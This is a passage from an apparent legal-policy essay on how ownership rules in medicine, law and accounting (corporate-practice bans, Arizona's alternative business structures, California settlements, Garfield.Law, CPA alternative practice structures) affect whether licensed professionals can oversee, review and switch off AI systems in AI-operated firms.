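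The company also needs the share-transfer agreement less. If Dr. Reyes ends the contract, the company can switch off the AI system, and two doctors working without it could see only about a sixth of the patients that twelve used to see. She would still struggle to leave even if a court struck out every clause that threatens her shares. She might be able to buy another company's AI, so her dependence would vary with the number of suppliers and whether she can take the patients' records with her.

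Staff resistance also becomes less likely when a practice has fewer clinicians. A company that loses the confidence of twelve clinicians has to find twelve licensed replacements, and patients will notice, but a recruiter can replace two quickly.

### Insurers as enforcers

Insurers have been challenging friendly professional corporations for two decades because a practice that breaks the ownership rules may lose its right to payment. In *State Farm v. Mallela* (2005), State Farm alleged that lay people in New York had paid doctors for the use of their names, set up medical corporations and taken the profits through management companies that charged inflated fees. It did not allege that the patients had received bad or unnecessary care. New York's highest court ruled that insurers could refuse to pay such practices even if their licensing papers were in order.

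The structure in *Allstate v. Northfield Medical Center* (2017) was cruder than Dr. Reyes's. A lawyer and a chiropractor in New Jersey had promoted an arrangement in which a chiropractor controlled a practice that a doctor nominally owned. The doctor signed an undated resignation letter, and the chiropractor who controlled the practice could fill in the date. The state's supreme court restored a trial judge's finding that the two promoters had broken the insurance fraud statute.

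In *Carothers v. Progressive* (2019), a New York case about a radiologist's practice, the insurer had to prove only that the practice had wilfully and materially broken the rules on who may own and control a medical corporation. It did not have to prove fraud in the ordinary sense.

Insurers are useful enforcers because they have the billing records, have money at stake, and can act before a patient gets hurt. But their interest is in not paying, and they have no role when patients pay for themselves, as they would at an AI-operated clinic that charges $30 a month by credit card.

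### Aspen Dental and Carbon Health

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced two settlements in 2026 that directly challenged the structure. Both rest on allegations. According to the law firm Akerman, the companies did not admit guilt, and the terms do not bind anyone else.

Aspen Dental supplies business services to more than a thousand dental offices and belongs to private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money, hoping to sell them at a profit. It entered California in 2019 and opened 19 offices. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026) alleges that the company designed and equipped the offices itself, down to the artwork in the bathrooms, and did not clearly identify an independent dentist as owner. The company also offered hygienists $50 for each set of clear aligners they sold to a new patient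 and $100 for each set they sold to an existing one.

Under the May 2026 settlement, Aspen agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution. It may not replace a practice's owner with a dentist it chooses, or make owners effectively give up the practice if they leave. It also may not base its fees on revenue, sales or profits, or pay the practice's employees according to sales. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures* (2026) notes that the restrictions extend to patient scheduling. According to Akerman, Aspen must also pay for an independent monitor for 36 months.

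Aspen had been through something similar in 2015, when, according to DentistryIQ's *Aspen Dental settlement raises questions about boundaries*, it agreed with New York's attorney general not to make decisions about patient care at its affiliated practices in the state.

Carbon Health is closer to the invented clinic, because a technology company ran it. It had more than 80 clinics in eight states, 54 of them in California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement with Carbon Health* (2026) says the management company could replace the clinics' physician-owner with a doctor of its choosing, but the owner could not replace the company without risking the practice. The state alleged that co-founder Eren Bali and other unlicensed officers directed staffing, advertising and negotiations with insurers. It also alleged overcharging, double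 billing and a hidden term that let the company charge patients' credit cards automatically.

According to Akerman's account of the complaint, the contracts left the practices very little freedom. The practices needed the company's consent to spend, borrow or sign a contract for more than $1,000. The company could also transfer the shares to another doctor if it decided, in its sole discretion, that the current owner was impairing its ability to provide management services.

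Carbon Health, which had filed for bankruptcy during the investigation, agreed in June 2026 to dismantle this structure and pay $4.4 million in penalties, or about $81,000 for each of its California clinics. The settlement imposed another $100,000 on Bali personally. Both settlements still needed court approval when Bonta announced them.

The personal penalty made a lay executive pay for controlling a medical practice, which a medical board could not have done by taking away a licence. The other terms would let Dr. Reyes keep her shares and stop the company from charging her a percentage of revenue, but a flat fee of $9.4 million would leave her just as dependent on the company's AI. Neither release mentions software.

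### Art Center Holdings and the power to replace the owner

*Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art* may decide whether a company breaks the ban merely by having the power to replace a practice's owner. Dr. Mark Surrey owned all of the Southern California Reproductive Center, a fertility practice, and had two contracts with WCE, its management company. The first made him an adviser to WCE, which could end that contract at any time for any reason. If WCE ended it, the second required him to transfer his shares to a doctor WCE identified.

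The investment firm BC Partners bought WCE in 2020, and relations deteriorated. Surrey's side alleges that WCE mismanaged the business and spent too little on equipment. WCE wanted the practice to dismiss one of its doctors, and Surrey refused. WCE ended Surrey's advisory contract and replaced him with another doctor. The practice then dismissed the doctor Surrey had refused to dismiss.

In April 2024, a Los Angeles judge found that WCE had unlawfully controlled the clinical side of the practice. He appointed a receiver, a neutral person who takes charge of disputed property, to return the practice to Surrey. He also suggested that the two contracts were themselves illegal, because they forced a doctor to follow orders on medical matters or lose his shares. WCE appealed.

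The attorney general and the California Medical Association filed friend-of-the-court briefs. They agree that WCE went too far when it used its power to get a doctor dismissed, but they disagree about whether holding such a power is illegal if it is never used. According to the law firm Benesch, no court had directly decided that question.

The attorney general thinks the power to replace a practice's owner amounts to control of the practice, at least where the management company can choose the new owner. A company that can remove the owner indirectly controls everything she controls, and she will know this even if it never threatens her. She has no equivalent power over the company. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California's Ban* (2026) describes management companies as vendors, but few vendors can take away a customer's business.

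The association concedes that an unlimited power of removal is strong evidence of improper control over the corporation, but says this power does not always bring control over medical decisions. Other directors or a chief medical officer might run clinical affairs independently, with policies that survive a change of owner. The association asks the court to look at who the manager is and how the practice works. Nonprofits that care for frail elderly people or people with HIV also use friendly professional corporations, so a flat ban could harm them.

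That argument is reasonable for a large medical group. It is much weaker for an AI-operated firm, because the association's safeguards are mostly other doctors and administrators who could stand up to the company, and such a firm would have few of them. In a clinic with two doctors, one person is likely to be the owner, the sole director and the chief medical officer.

The trial court's remedy was also limited, because the judge refused to appoint a receiver for the non-clinical business. WCE could therefore keep the assets that the practice needed to operate. Saran, Watkins and colleagues observe that the practice's survival would probably depend on a deal between Surrey and WCE. Surrey got back a practice that had doctors. If the AI counted as a non-clinical asset, Dr. Reyes would get back her shares but not the AI that treated the clinic's patients.

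In May 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker expected a ruling on the appeal within months, but it was still pending when another firm, Akerman, reviewed the year's cases after the Carbon Health settlement.

### New statutes in Oregon and California

Oregon rewrote its ban in June 2025 with Senate Bill 951. The new rules have applied since January 2026 to arrangements that began after the law passed, while older ones have until January 2029 to comply, according to McDermott's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill*. A management company may not own most of a practice's shares, and its employees may not take pay from it to direct the practice. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes* also lists limits on agreements that restrict the sale of the practice's shares.

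The broadest rule forbids a management company from exercising "de facto control" over a practice's administrative, business or clinical operations in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Setting prices, choosing diagnostic codes and negotiating with insurers can all count as such control. According to the American Med Spa Association's *Oregon Bill Restricts MSOs*, the company may still help with these tasks as long as it does not control them.

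The company may not take the practice's shares purely at its own discretion, but the law leaves it one way to do so. The law firm Proskauer notes that the agreement can allow a transfer if the practice breaches the management contract. A company that writes a demanding enough contract could perhaps find a breach when it needed one.

A group of emergency doctors in Eugene soon used the new law successfully to oppose a national staffing firm that tried to take over their contract with local hospitals (Olgin, 2026, *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle*). The case is encouraging, but it depended on an existing group of doctors with an interest in keeping their jobs. An AI-operated clinic might never have had such a group.

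Software clinics could also fall outside a law like this. Oregon's *Senate Bill 951* (2025), as first introduced, exempted telemedicine companies with no physical presence in the state from the rule against owning or managing a practice. An AI-run clinic needs no building in Oregon, so it could easily qualify for such an exemption.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers a narrower set of companies, namely private equity groups and hedge funds involved with medical or dental practices. It excludes hospitals. A software company that used its own profits to start a clinic would probably be outside it too, though the older ban would still apply. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and recover the cost of doing so.

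The law bars investors from interfering with a doctor's professional judgment, such as by determining which diagnostic tests are appropriate, what treatment options a patient has or how many patients a doctor sees in a given time. It also bars them from controlling certain functions, including the content of medical records, the hiring of doctors based on their clinical ability, billing codes and the approval of medical equipment. Contract terms that break these rules are void. Investors also may not use a contract to stop doctors from criticizing the quality of care.

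The rules are mostly old. Winston & Strawn's *California Codifies Restrictions on Corporate Practice of Medicine* says they follow longstanding guidance from the state's medical board and predicts little change for investors who already had good legal advice. Aspen Dental's example suggests that some investors lacked such advice or didn't follow it.

### Why companies defend the arrangement

A doctor who wants to open five clinics may not be able to borrow enough money. Saran, Watkins and colleagues argue that a friendly professional corporation gives practices affordable capital and lets doctors concentrate on patients. The California Medical Association mentions an $800 million investment that created 67 primary care clinics for elderly people. Investors will be reluctant to provide such sums if the practice's owner can take it away from them the following year.

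But investors can protect themselves against a physician-owner's death, disability or loss of licence without being able to remove her at will. They can also agree on successors in advance or have two physician-owners, both of which Saran, Watkins and colleagues recommend. The same lawyers warn, however, that weaker control over the shares may prevent a company from combining the practice's accounts and taxes with its own.

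Critics also doubt that lay investors are the problem. Hannon (2026), in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger*, argues that the evidence linking them to rising costs is weak and that hospital mergers and past policies are more likely causes. The attorney general's brief cites contrary studies. Yashaswini Singh and colleagues found that prices rose by 11% after private equity firms bought dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices, and Atul Gupta and colleagues found 11% higher mortality among residents of nursing homes that such firms owned.

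The evidence is stronger on prices than on quality. Alexander Borsa and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and found higher costs but mixed effects on care, with more signs of harm than of improvement. Much of the evidence of the worst harm comes from hospitals and nursing homes, where the financial pressures differ from those in a doctor's office. The finding most relevant to the ban is probably Singh's that retina practices used more expensive drugs after private equity firms bought them. The owners' interests seem to have influenced prescribing, though the study does not show that anyone ordered a doctor to change a drug. None of these studies included AI-run clinics.

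The industry's complaint about unclear standards is harder to dismiss. *The Recent California AG Settlement Is a Wake-Up Call* (Saran, Scalzo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the attorney general's positions in the Aspen case go beyond current California law. Even he accepts that contracts without the disputed clauses need a case-by-case assessment. He also says plainly in his brief that a common practice can be illegal, so a company can follow one for years before learning that it broke the law. But vague standards have one advantage when technology is changing, because a precise list from 2015 would have covered appointment books and X-ray machines but nothing that a language model does.

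### Models, prompts and default settings

A lay company that supplies a clinic's AI can influence treatment without speaking to a doctor. It chooses the model, writes the prompt (the model's standing instructions) and sets the defaults, such as which drug appears first on the screen. None of the courts in the cases above decided whether the ban covers these choices, but the ban's wording gives some guidance.

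The prompt is the clearest case. Suppose the company writes it so that the software offers naproxen first for joint pain and orders blood tests only if the patient asks. A manager who gave a doctor those instructions would be deciding which tests are appropriate, which California's Senate Bill 351 forbids investors to do. It would be risky for the company to argue that the law protects the judgment of physicians and that its prompt instructs only a program. The law's stated purpose is to keep treatment decisions exclusively with licensed providers, so the company would be admitting that it had given them to something else.

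Choosing a model is more like buying equipment. In *Marik v. Superior Court* (1987), the court used the purchase of an X-ray machine to show why business and medical decisions are hard to separate. The machine's price and the income it brings in are business matters, but the type of machine and the skill needed to operate it are medical ones. Choosing between a cheaper model and a more accurate one mixes the two in the same way. If a court counts the model as medical equipment, the doctor must approve it. It is less clear whether her approval still holds after the supplier updates the model, or how much her approval counts if she had no way to test it.

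Defaults are the easiest form of control to overlook. A program that puts a new case in front of Dr. Reyes every 40 seconds in effect sets how many patients she sees, and Senate Bill 351 explicitly covers that decision. Regulators have treated the design of a system as a form of pressure before: Aspen's 2015 agreement in New York barred scheduling systems that encouraged unnecessary treatment. Putting a drug at the top of a list is harder to call interference, since she can scroll down.

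Small design choices can still be worth a lot of money to a company. Practice Fusion, which sold medical records software, took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build an alert that encouraged doctors to prescribe long-acting opioids. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Prosecutors could treat the payment as a kickback because it came from a drug company. If a management company adjusts an alert to increase its own clinic's income, there may be no outside payment to prosecute, and enforcement would have to rely on the corporate practice ban.

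Senate Bill 351 lets investors assist with equipment, records and billing as long as the doctor keeps ultimate responsibility or final approval, but it makes no such allowance for decisions about tests and treatment. The company would therefore prefer to call its prompt a feature of the records system and ask Dr. Reyes to sign a form approving it. If a court accepted that label, her signature would be a fairly good defence, even if she had never seen the line about blood tests.

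## Outside owners in law and accounting firms

Most states bar outside investors from owning law firms, even through the kind of paper ownership that a friendly professional corporation provides in medicine. Arizona dropped this rule in 2021. Investors there may own a law firm openly, but the firm must hold an entity licence. Such a licence belongs to the firm itself, usually on condition that named individuals answer for its compliance. Accountancy boards have long issued something similar to audit firms.

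An AI-operated firm needs a lot of money for software before it has many clients, so it will probably have outside owners wherever the law allows them. At some point someone at the firm will notice that the software is getting something wrong and want to switch it off, and the owners may disagree.

### Rule 5.4 and the reasons for it

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which state courts adopt with changes. Under Model Rule 5.4, a lawyer may not share legal fees with a nonlawyer, apart from small exceptions such as payments to a dead colleague's estate. She may not form a partnership with a nonlawyer if any of the partnership's work is legal practice. Nobody who employs, pays or recommends her may direct her professional judgment. She may not practise in a for-profit company if a nonlawyer owns any share of it or serves as a director or officer.

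The usual reason is that clients can't see why their lawyer gave a particular piece of advice. If she recommends accepting a $40,000 settlement, the offer may be good, or an investor may want cash before the end of the quarter. In *Arizona's Alternative Business Structures*, Gallagher gives this kind of pressure over settlements as an example of the risk. Yosi Yahoudai, co-founder of a California injury firm, told The Washington Times (2026) that firms with nonlawyer owners could become more interested in profits than in helping people.

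Lawyers who own firms want profits too. A partner paid a share of the winnings also gains from a quick settlement, but she can lose her licence, and an investor usually has none. Critics of Rule 5.4 think its drawbacks outweigh this protection. According to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), a growing number of scholars believe the rule cuts law firms off from the technology and finance that have changed the rest of the economy.

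The rule stops a software company from owning a law firm or taking a percentage of its fees. It does not set a minimum number of lawyers, so one lawyer who built or bought an AI system could own the whole firm and run it almost alone.

### How Arizona licenses a firm

Arizona's supreme court voted unanimously in August 2020 to delete its version of Rule 5.4, which it had decided was an economic restriction and not an ethical rule. Since January 2021 the court has licensed alternative business structures (ABSs), which are law firms with nonlawyer owners or managers. The licence doesn't change who may practise law, so an ABS still needs lawyers for reserved acts. Utah's programme went further and allowed some companies to deliver legal services through nonlawyers or software.

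The Arizona Supreme Court approves people as well as firms. Its December order, *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025), requires approval for anyone with a direct economic interest of at least 25%, up from 10%, and for anyone with the legal right to exercise decision-making authority. The committee that advises the court looks into their criminal convictions, professional discipline and any history of fraud. Four investors with 24% each could now own almost an entire firm without their shares requiring approval, though any of them with authority to "substantially influence" its policies or operations would still need it.

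A company that supplies the firm's AI can count as an owner. The order treats a software fee as an economic interest if the fee depends on the firm's revenue or profits. A supplier that took 30% of revenue would probably need approval, but one that charged a flat $3 million might not. An AI system that interviews clients and drafts their documents has a large influence on a firm's operations. However, the definition covers authority held by law or by agreement, and the supplier could argue that it only sold the firm a tool.

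Every firm must also appoint a compliance lawyer, an Arizona lawyer in good standing with decision-making authority in the firm. She may serve no more than three firms. The December order expanded her duties, and she must now "independently and actively supervise the firm". She must report substantial breaches to the State Bar, audit the firm's policies twice a year, and make sure that only authorized people practise law.

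An earlier Arizona Supreme Court order with the same title, issued in March 2025, contains a code of conduct for owners. They must not interfere with the professional independence of the firm's lawyers, and they are individually responsible for the firm's compliance. Arizona can discipline them even though they have no law licence. In California, by contrast, the attorney general had to sue to make an executive of Carbon Health pay for controlling a medical practice. An Arizona firm can face probation, suspension for up to three years or the loss of its licence, and Gallagher notes that civil penalties can reach $1 million.

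The programme grew from 19 firms in 2022 to 136 in April 2025, according to Stanford Law School, and to 151 by the time Gallagher wrote. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) states that the court granted 51 licences in 2024 and refused none. Of those 51 firms, 47 were already in the business of law, and four were mainly technology, marketing or other companies. The unit that runs the programme had a staff of three, plus some part-time and outside help.

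Many of these firms have little to do with Arizona. Reporters at the *Arizona Republic* found that at least half did business in other states and only a tenth emphasized Arizona in their marketing, according to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). Some worked more like call centres, finding clients through advertising and passing them to lawyers around the country.

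The Arizona Supreme Court responded in March 2026 with *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026), which requires that a licence "at least in part" benefit people in Arizona and that a firm's lawyers at least in part provide legal services. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) describes the second change as a rule against firms that only make referrals. That requirement would presumably also rule out a firm whose software did all the legal work, but one lawyer with a handful of clients might be enough to meet it.

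### KPMG Law US and Eudia Counsel

KPMG Law US, part of one of the world's four largest accounting networks, received its licence in February 2025. The Arizona Supreme Court's order, *Alternative Business Structure Application of KPMG Law US, LLC* (2025), required the firm's compliance lawyer to audit its policies twice a year, months before that became a general rule. The firm must also operate as described in its application and may not do legal work for anyone whose financial statements KPMG audits.

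The restriction on audit clients mainly protects investors and lenders who rely on KPMG's audits. Federal rules already bar a public company's auditor from acting as its lawyer, since an auditor who also argues the company's side of a dispute is poorly placed to judge its accounts. According to The Washington Times, KPMG Law US offers businesses legal services "powered by artificial intelligence". The order sets no conditions on the firm's use of AI, so its legal clients depend on the general rules and the compliance lawyer.

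Eudia Counsel is closer to an AI-operated firm. Eudia, a Californian company that sells AI to corporate legal departments, opened it in 2025 under an Arizona licence. The company that builds the software therefore has its own law firm to use it, and doesn't need a management contract to connect the two. Eudia's typical customers are large companies whose own lawyers can check the work, which would be much harder for a tenant facing eviction.

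### California's fee-sharing ban

California still prohibits nonlawyer ownership, but an Arizona firm could find clients in the state and refer them to a Californian lawyer for a share of the fee. California banned this arrangement in October 2025 with Assembly Bill 931. According to GovBuddy's *AB 931* (2025), Californian lawyers may not share fees directly or indirectly with an out-of-state ABS under contracts made from January 2026. The ban expires in January 2030 and does not apply to nonprofit organizations.

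A lawyer can still share fees if she is also licensed in the ABS's home state, the fee is for legal services there, and that state's conduct rules apply. Courts can approve other arrangements. A lawyer who breaks the law faces discipline and must pay $10,000 per violation or three times the consumer's losses, whichever is greater.

The law also exempts contracts for a specific dollar amount, as long as no payment depends on a referral or on how much a client recovers. So an Arizona AI firm could probably still draft motions for a California lawyer at $200 each. The lawyer who filed them would answer to her own court for their contents, a check that is missing from many of the referral deals the law was meant to stop.

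Other states have also resisted Arizona's experiment. Rich, Porte and colleagues (2025) report in *So You Want to Start an Arizona Alternative Business Structure?* that lawyers in Texas may not join a firm with nonlawyer owners, even if the firm's home state allows such ownership. In April 2026, bills against such firms were advancing in Colorado and Illinois, but Washington's bar had approved a pilot of its own.

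### Management companies for law firms

Investors can also follow the medical pattern and buy a management company that serves a law firm, while the lawyers keep the firm itself. Brahin, Porte and Rich (2025), in *Regulatory Retrenchment in California*, conclude that Assembly Bill 931 does not appear to ban this arrangement if it is properly structured. Rich and colleagues note that Texas lets lawyers and nonlawyers own a company together if it does not practise law. McDermott Will & Schulte, a large law firm, confirmed in November 2025 that it had held early talks about outside investment.

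Rule 5.4 makes the arrangement harder to abuse in law than in medicine. The rule bans sharing fees, so the management company cannot charge a percentage of what clients pay, although a high flat fee may have much the same effect. Another model rule, 5.6, generally forbids agreements that stop lawyers from practising after they leave a firm. Clients can therefore follow their lawyer to a new firm, which gives her some bargaining power.

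But if the management company also owns an AI system that does most of the work, she is nearly as stuck as Dr. Reyes. Three lawyers who used its software to handle 6,000 debt cases a year could leave and invite every client to come with them, but if all the clients came, each lawyer would have to handle 2,000 cases a year by hand.

### Garfield.Law and the English regulator

Nonlawyers have been able to own English law firms for more than a decade, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates firms as well as individual solicitors. England reserves less legal work for authorized providers than most of the United States does. Anyone may give legal advice, but conducting a court case on someone else's behalf requires authorization. An AI company that only tells customers whether they have a good claim could therefore operate without authorization, but it would generally need authorization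 to issue the claim for them.

In May 2025 the SRA announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services purely through AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield began with business debts of up to £10,000, which the small claims court handles.

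A plumber, for example, uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks for problems, such as an expired legal time limit, and advises him whether he has a claim. It also checks company records to see whether the debtor can pay. He can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening court action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, Garfield asks the plumber about any reasons the debtor gave and drafts an answer. It can go on to issue the claim, ask for judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, deal with a defence, and prepare the documents and written argument for trial.

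The plumber has to approve every step. This is a useful check on the facts, because he knows whether he fitted the boiler and whether anyone paid him. But he can't tell whether Garfield has applied the time limit correctly, and he is paying £7.50 because he doesn't want to learn how. His approval therefore can't replace responsible review by a solicitor.

Garfield may not propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area because language models can invent cases. This prevents errors like the citation of *Carr v. Gateway*, a non-existent case, in Graciela Dela Torre's court papers. The limit is sensible for small debt claims, which depend mostly on who agreed to pay what, but it would severely restrict a firm that handled appeals.

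Lawyers also check the output. At the launch, Young followed live claims through the system and reviewed every document it generated. He planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he was confident in the results. The firm had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister. At 20,000 claims a year, each of those five lawyers would have 4,000, or about 16 every working day, which would be a good reason to sample. With sampling, though, many clients' cases could go from invoice to judgment without a lawyer at the firm reading them.

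Named solicitors nevertheless remain responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry minimum insurance, so a client who loses a good claim because of a software error has a realistic chance of compensation. Someone who relied on a general chatbot for the same claim would probably have to sue the company that built it and get past its terms of use.

Authorization took eight months, and the SRA examined the product as well as the people and the risks. Arizona's committee must consider whether a firm maintains proper standards of work, but its published criteria do not mention testing software. The English approach seems better suited to an AI-operated firm, because the firm's quality depends heavily on its AI system, and background checks on the owners would reveal little about that system.

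Garfield is a fairly easy case because Young is a founder as well as a solicitor, so he can stop the system without persuading a distant owner. But Garfield also has outside investors, and a future sale could leave the solicitors working for people who know less about litigation and care more about the number of claims.

### CPA ownership and the alternative practice structure

Under the accountancy model act, CPAs must hold more than half of the financial interest and voting rights in any firm that performs audits. The other owners must actively work in the firm or an affiliate, so an investment fund can't buy a 49% stake as a passive investor.

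Investors get around these limits with an alternative practice structure, which splits the firm in two. The CPA firm keeps the permit, belongs mostly or entirely to CPAs and signs the audit opinions. A separate company, which anyone can own, does the tax and consulting work. That company employs most of the staff, owns the technology and supplies both to the CPA firm under a services agreement. Because so little accounting work needs a licence, the investors' company often earns most of the money itself, whereas a management company in medicine supports the medical practice that earns it.

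Private equity firms have bought into many of the largest American accounting firms this way. TowerBrook's investment in EisnerAmper in 2021 started the current wave. In 2024, New Mountain Capital led an investment in Grant Thornton, and Hellman & Friedman and Valeas invested in Baker Tilly. New Mountain sold its stake in Citrin Cooperman to a group led by Blackstone in early 2025. In such a structure, the company that owns the CPAs' software and employs most of their colleagues may therefore change hands every few years.

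Some investors are buying accounting firms to automate them. Crete Professionals Alliance, a group backed by the investment firm Thrive Capital, supplies AI tools to the firms it buys. In 2025, it planned to spend about $500 million on buying more firms.

Regulators have focused on whether an auditor is independent of the company it audits. Suppose a private equity fund owns both the services company and a chain of dental offices. If the CPA firm audits the dental chain, it is auditing a business whose owner also owns the CPA firm's computers. The AICPA's ethics code applies its full independence rules to people who can directly control the CPA firm's owners, and lighter rules to people further up. In 2025, its ethics committee began to reconsider how well those rules suit private equity. The Securities and Exchange Commission has its own, generally stricter rules for audits of public companies.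 Paul Munter, then its acting chief accountant, warned in 2022 that outside investment in an audit firm could make it harder to comply with those rules.

A firm could satisfy all of these rules and still be unable to overrule its investors about AI. If the fund owned no audit clients, the independence rules would hardly govern who chose the software that tests a client's transactions or how many transactions it flags for human review. The AICPA's newer quality standards, which firms had to adopt by December 2025, are more relevant because they make the CPA firm responsible for the suitability of its technology, including technology from an outside supplier.

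Auditors have at least once used their position against an outside owner. In 1999 the tax company H&R Block bought the non-audit business of McGladrey & Pullen, whose audit partners continued in a separate CPA firm. Ten years later the CPA firm gave notice that it would end its services agreement with the H&R Block business. The two sides made a new agreement in 2010, and in 2011 the CPA firm bought the business back. Its partners had clients, staff and licences that H&R Block could not easily replace. Three partners signing for an AI-operated firm would be much easier to replace, at least if the firm's clients had mostly dealt with the software.

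### Stopping the AI without the owners' consent

A hypothetical firm defends tenants against eviction. Its AI interviews the tenants, drafts their answers to the landlords' claims and sends each answer to one of two lawyers for filing. One lawyer, Ms. Keller, discovers that the software has been miscounting the days before a deadline whenever there is a public holiday. She wants to switch it off for a week, which would cost the firm $400,000 in fees. The owners want to leave it running while the engineers look for the error.

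| Arrangement | What Ms. Keller can do | What the owners can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law firm that she owns | Switch the AI off | She is the owner, so nobody can overrule her |
| Ordinary law firm that another lawyer owns | Refuse to file the papers | Dismiss her and file them himself |
| Her own firm, with a management company | Stop using the AI | The management company's owners can keep the software and go on charging its fee |
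| Arizona ABS, with her as compliance lawyer | Order a halt and report to the State Bar | Dismiss her and propose a replacement |

A ban on outside owners gives her complete control only in the first row. In the second row, the owner also has a law licence, which gives him a good reason to listen to her, but the ban doesn't protect her from him. It only restricts who can own the firm, and an owner who needs the $400,000 may be tempted to take a risk with the deadlines even if he is a lawyer.

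Arizona's licence gives Ms. Keller a stronger formal position as an employee. Her authority to supervise the firm comes with her job as compliance lawyer. If the owners overrule her, they may be interfering with the professional independence of the firm's lawyers, and the state can discipline owners personally for that. They are also barred from trying to stop her from giving information to an investigation. The committee must approve any change of compliance lawyer, so if the owners replaced her after a dispute over missed deadlines, they would have to find a willing successor and present that person to the regulator.

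Even so, none of the orders from 2025 and 2026 forbids the owners to dismiss her. She would have 30 days to notify the authorities that she had left, and the software could miss many deadlines in that time. She can make it expensive for the owners to keep the AI running, but she can't be sure of stopping it. A rule that keeps her order in force until the State Bar has reviewed it would protect the tenants better than another audit of the firm's written policies.

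In an audit firm, the partner who signs the audit opinion has a more effective veto over the audit work. If she refuses to sign, the client has no valid opinion to show its bank. The investors can't sign in her place, though they may be able to pressure her through the services agreement. But she has no such veto over the investors' tax business, where the same AI might prepare thousands of returns without needing a CPA's signature.

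### Complaints and access to lawyers

Researchers and journalists disagree sharply about whether outside ownership has harmed clients. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) found that consumer harm in Arizona and Utah "remains minimal". According to LawNext, Utah had recorded 20 complaints by April 2025, or about one for every 5,869 legal services. Only two Arizona firms had faced formal discipline.

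The *Arizona Republic* interviewed clients and read court records, and found accusations that more than a dozen licensed firms, about a tenth of the total, had harmed clients or broken consumer protection laws. The allegations included illegal automated calls and, in Alabama, a deceptive scheme involving people injured in car accidents. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money by advising applicants. Ann Timmer, Arizona's chief justice, defended the programme, telling the paper it was "unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time".

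The two accounts are compatible. Formal discipline in Arizona depends on a complaint and an investigation, so a low figure can mean that firms behave well or that nobody has caught them. The *Republic* collected accusations, some of which may be wrong. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that she had not yet seen data on whether ABS firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. Without that comparison, it is hard to blame the ownership rules, since ordinary injury lawyers have had scandals too.

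Arizona's disciplinary record is small but relevant to firms with few lawyers. In 2024, one ABS went on probation and had to join a programme to improve how it communicated with clients, supervised staff and avoided unauthorized practice. The State Bar also reprimanded one of the compliance lawyers for failings in managing the firm and supervising nonlawyers. The regulator can evidently hold a compliance lawyer to account, at least after harm has occurred.

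The evidence on access is weaker still. Matt Freund, who runs the licensed firm ClaimsHero, writes in Bloomberg Government's *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026) that his company has represented more than 100,000 clients at no upfront cost. He also cites the Stanford finding that 85% of Arizona's ABSs intend to serve individual consumers. Freund has an obvious interest in the programme, and the 85% figure reflects only what firms planned to do. Law professors Edward Adams and John Matheson argue that the new structures increase access for people on low and middle incomes, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026). In *New report on Arizona program on alternative business structures* (2026), a legal-ethics blogger is more sceptical, saying the data they have seen over the years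 suggest more innovation and profit but not necessarily more affordable help.

Stanford Law School reports that Arizona's ABSs are increasingly concentrated in personal injury and mass lawsuits. Lawyers already take those cases for a share of the winnings, so someone with a strong claim after a car crash could usually find a lawyer before 2021. A tenant defending her home could not find one this way because she would win no money to share, and an investor has little reason to pay for her defence unless software makes it very cheap. The only approved nonprofits focused on people with low incomes were in Utah, where they could use helpers who were not lawyers. Utah has since cut its programme from 39 organizations to 11.

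## What a licensed person must do for review to count

Ms. Keller could try to stop her firm's software only because she had noticed that it miscounted deadlines. If she had been filing 300 answers a day without opening them, authority over the owners would not have helped the tenants. The third condition, that the licensee reviews the work, is also the easiest of the five to fake, because the file can show the same approval whether the licensee thought about the work for an hour or just clicked a button.

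### Four requirements

To review an AI's output responsibly, a licensee needs the facts, enough time, the competence to judge the output, and the power to refuse it without penalty.

The licensed reviewer needs the software's full interview with the patient, the pharmacy's record of the patient's other drugs, and a way to reach the patient. A summary of the interview isn't enough, because the software never asked about blood thinners and nothing in its summary would look wrong to her.

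She also needs time to read all this and sometimes to make a phone call. The company often controls how much time she has. Some telehealth companies, for example, have fixed the length of visits.

A competent reviewer needs ordinary medical knowledge, which a pathologist who hasn't prescribed a painkiller in twenty years may lack. The reviewer also needs to know how the particular software fails. It can write an immaculate note without having asked about blood thinners, while a nervous trainee who forgot to ask would probably write a patchy note, and the reviewer would see that something was wrong.

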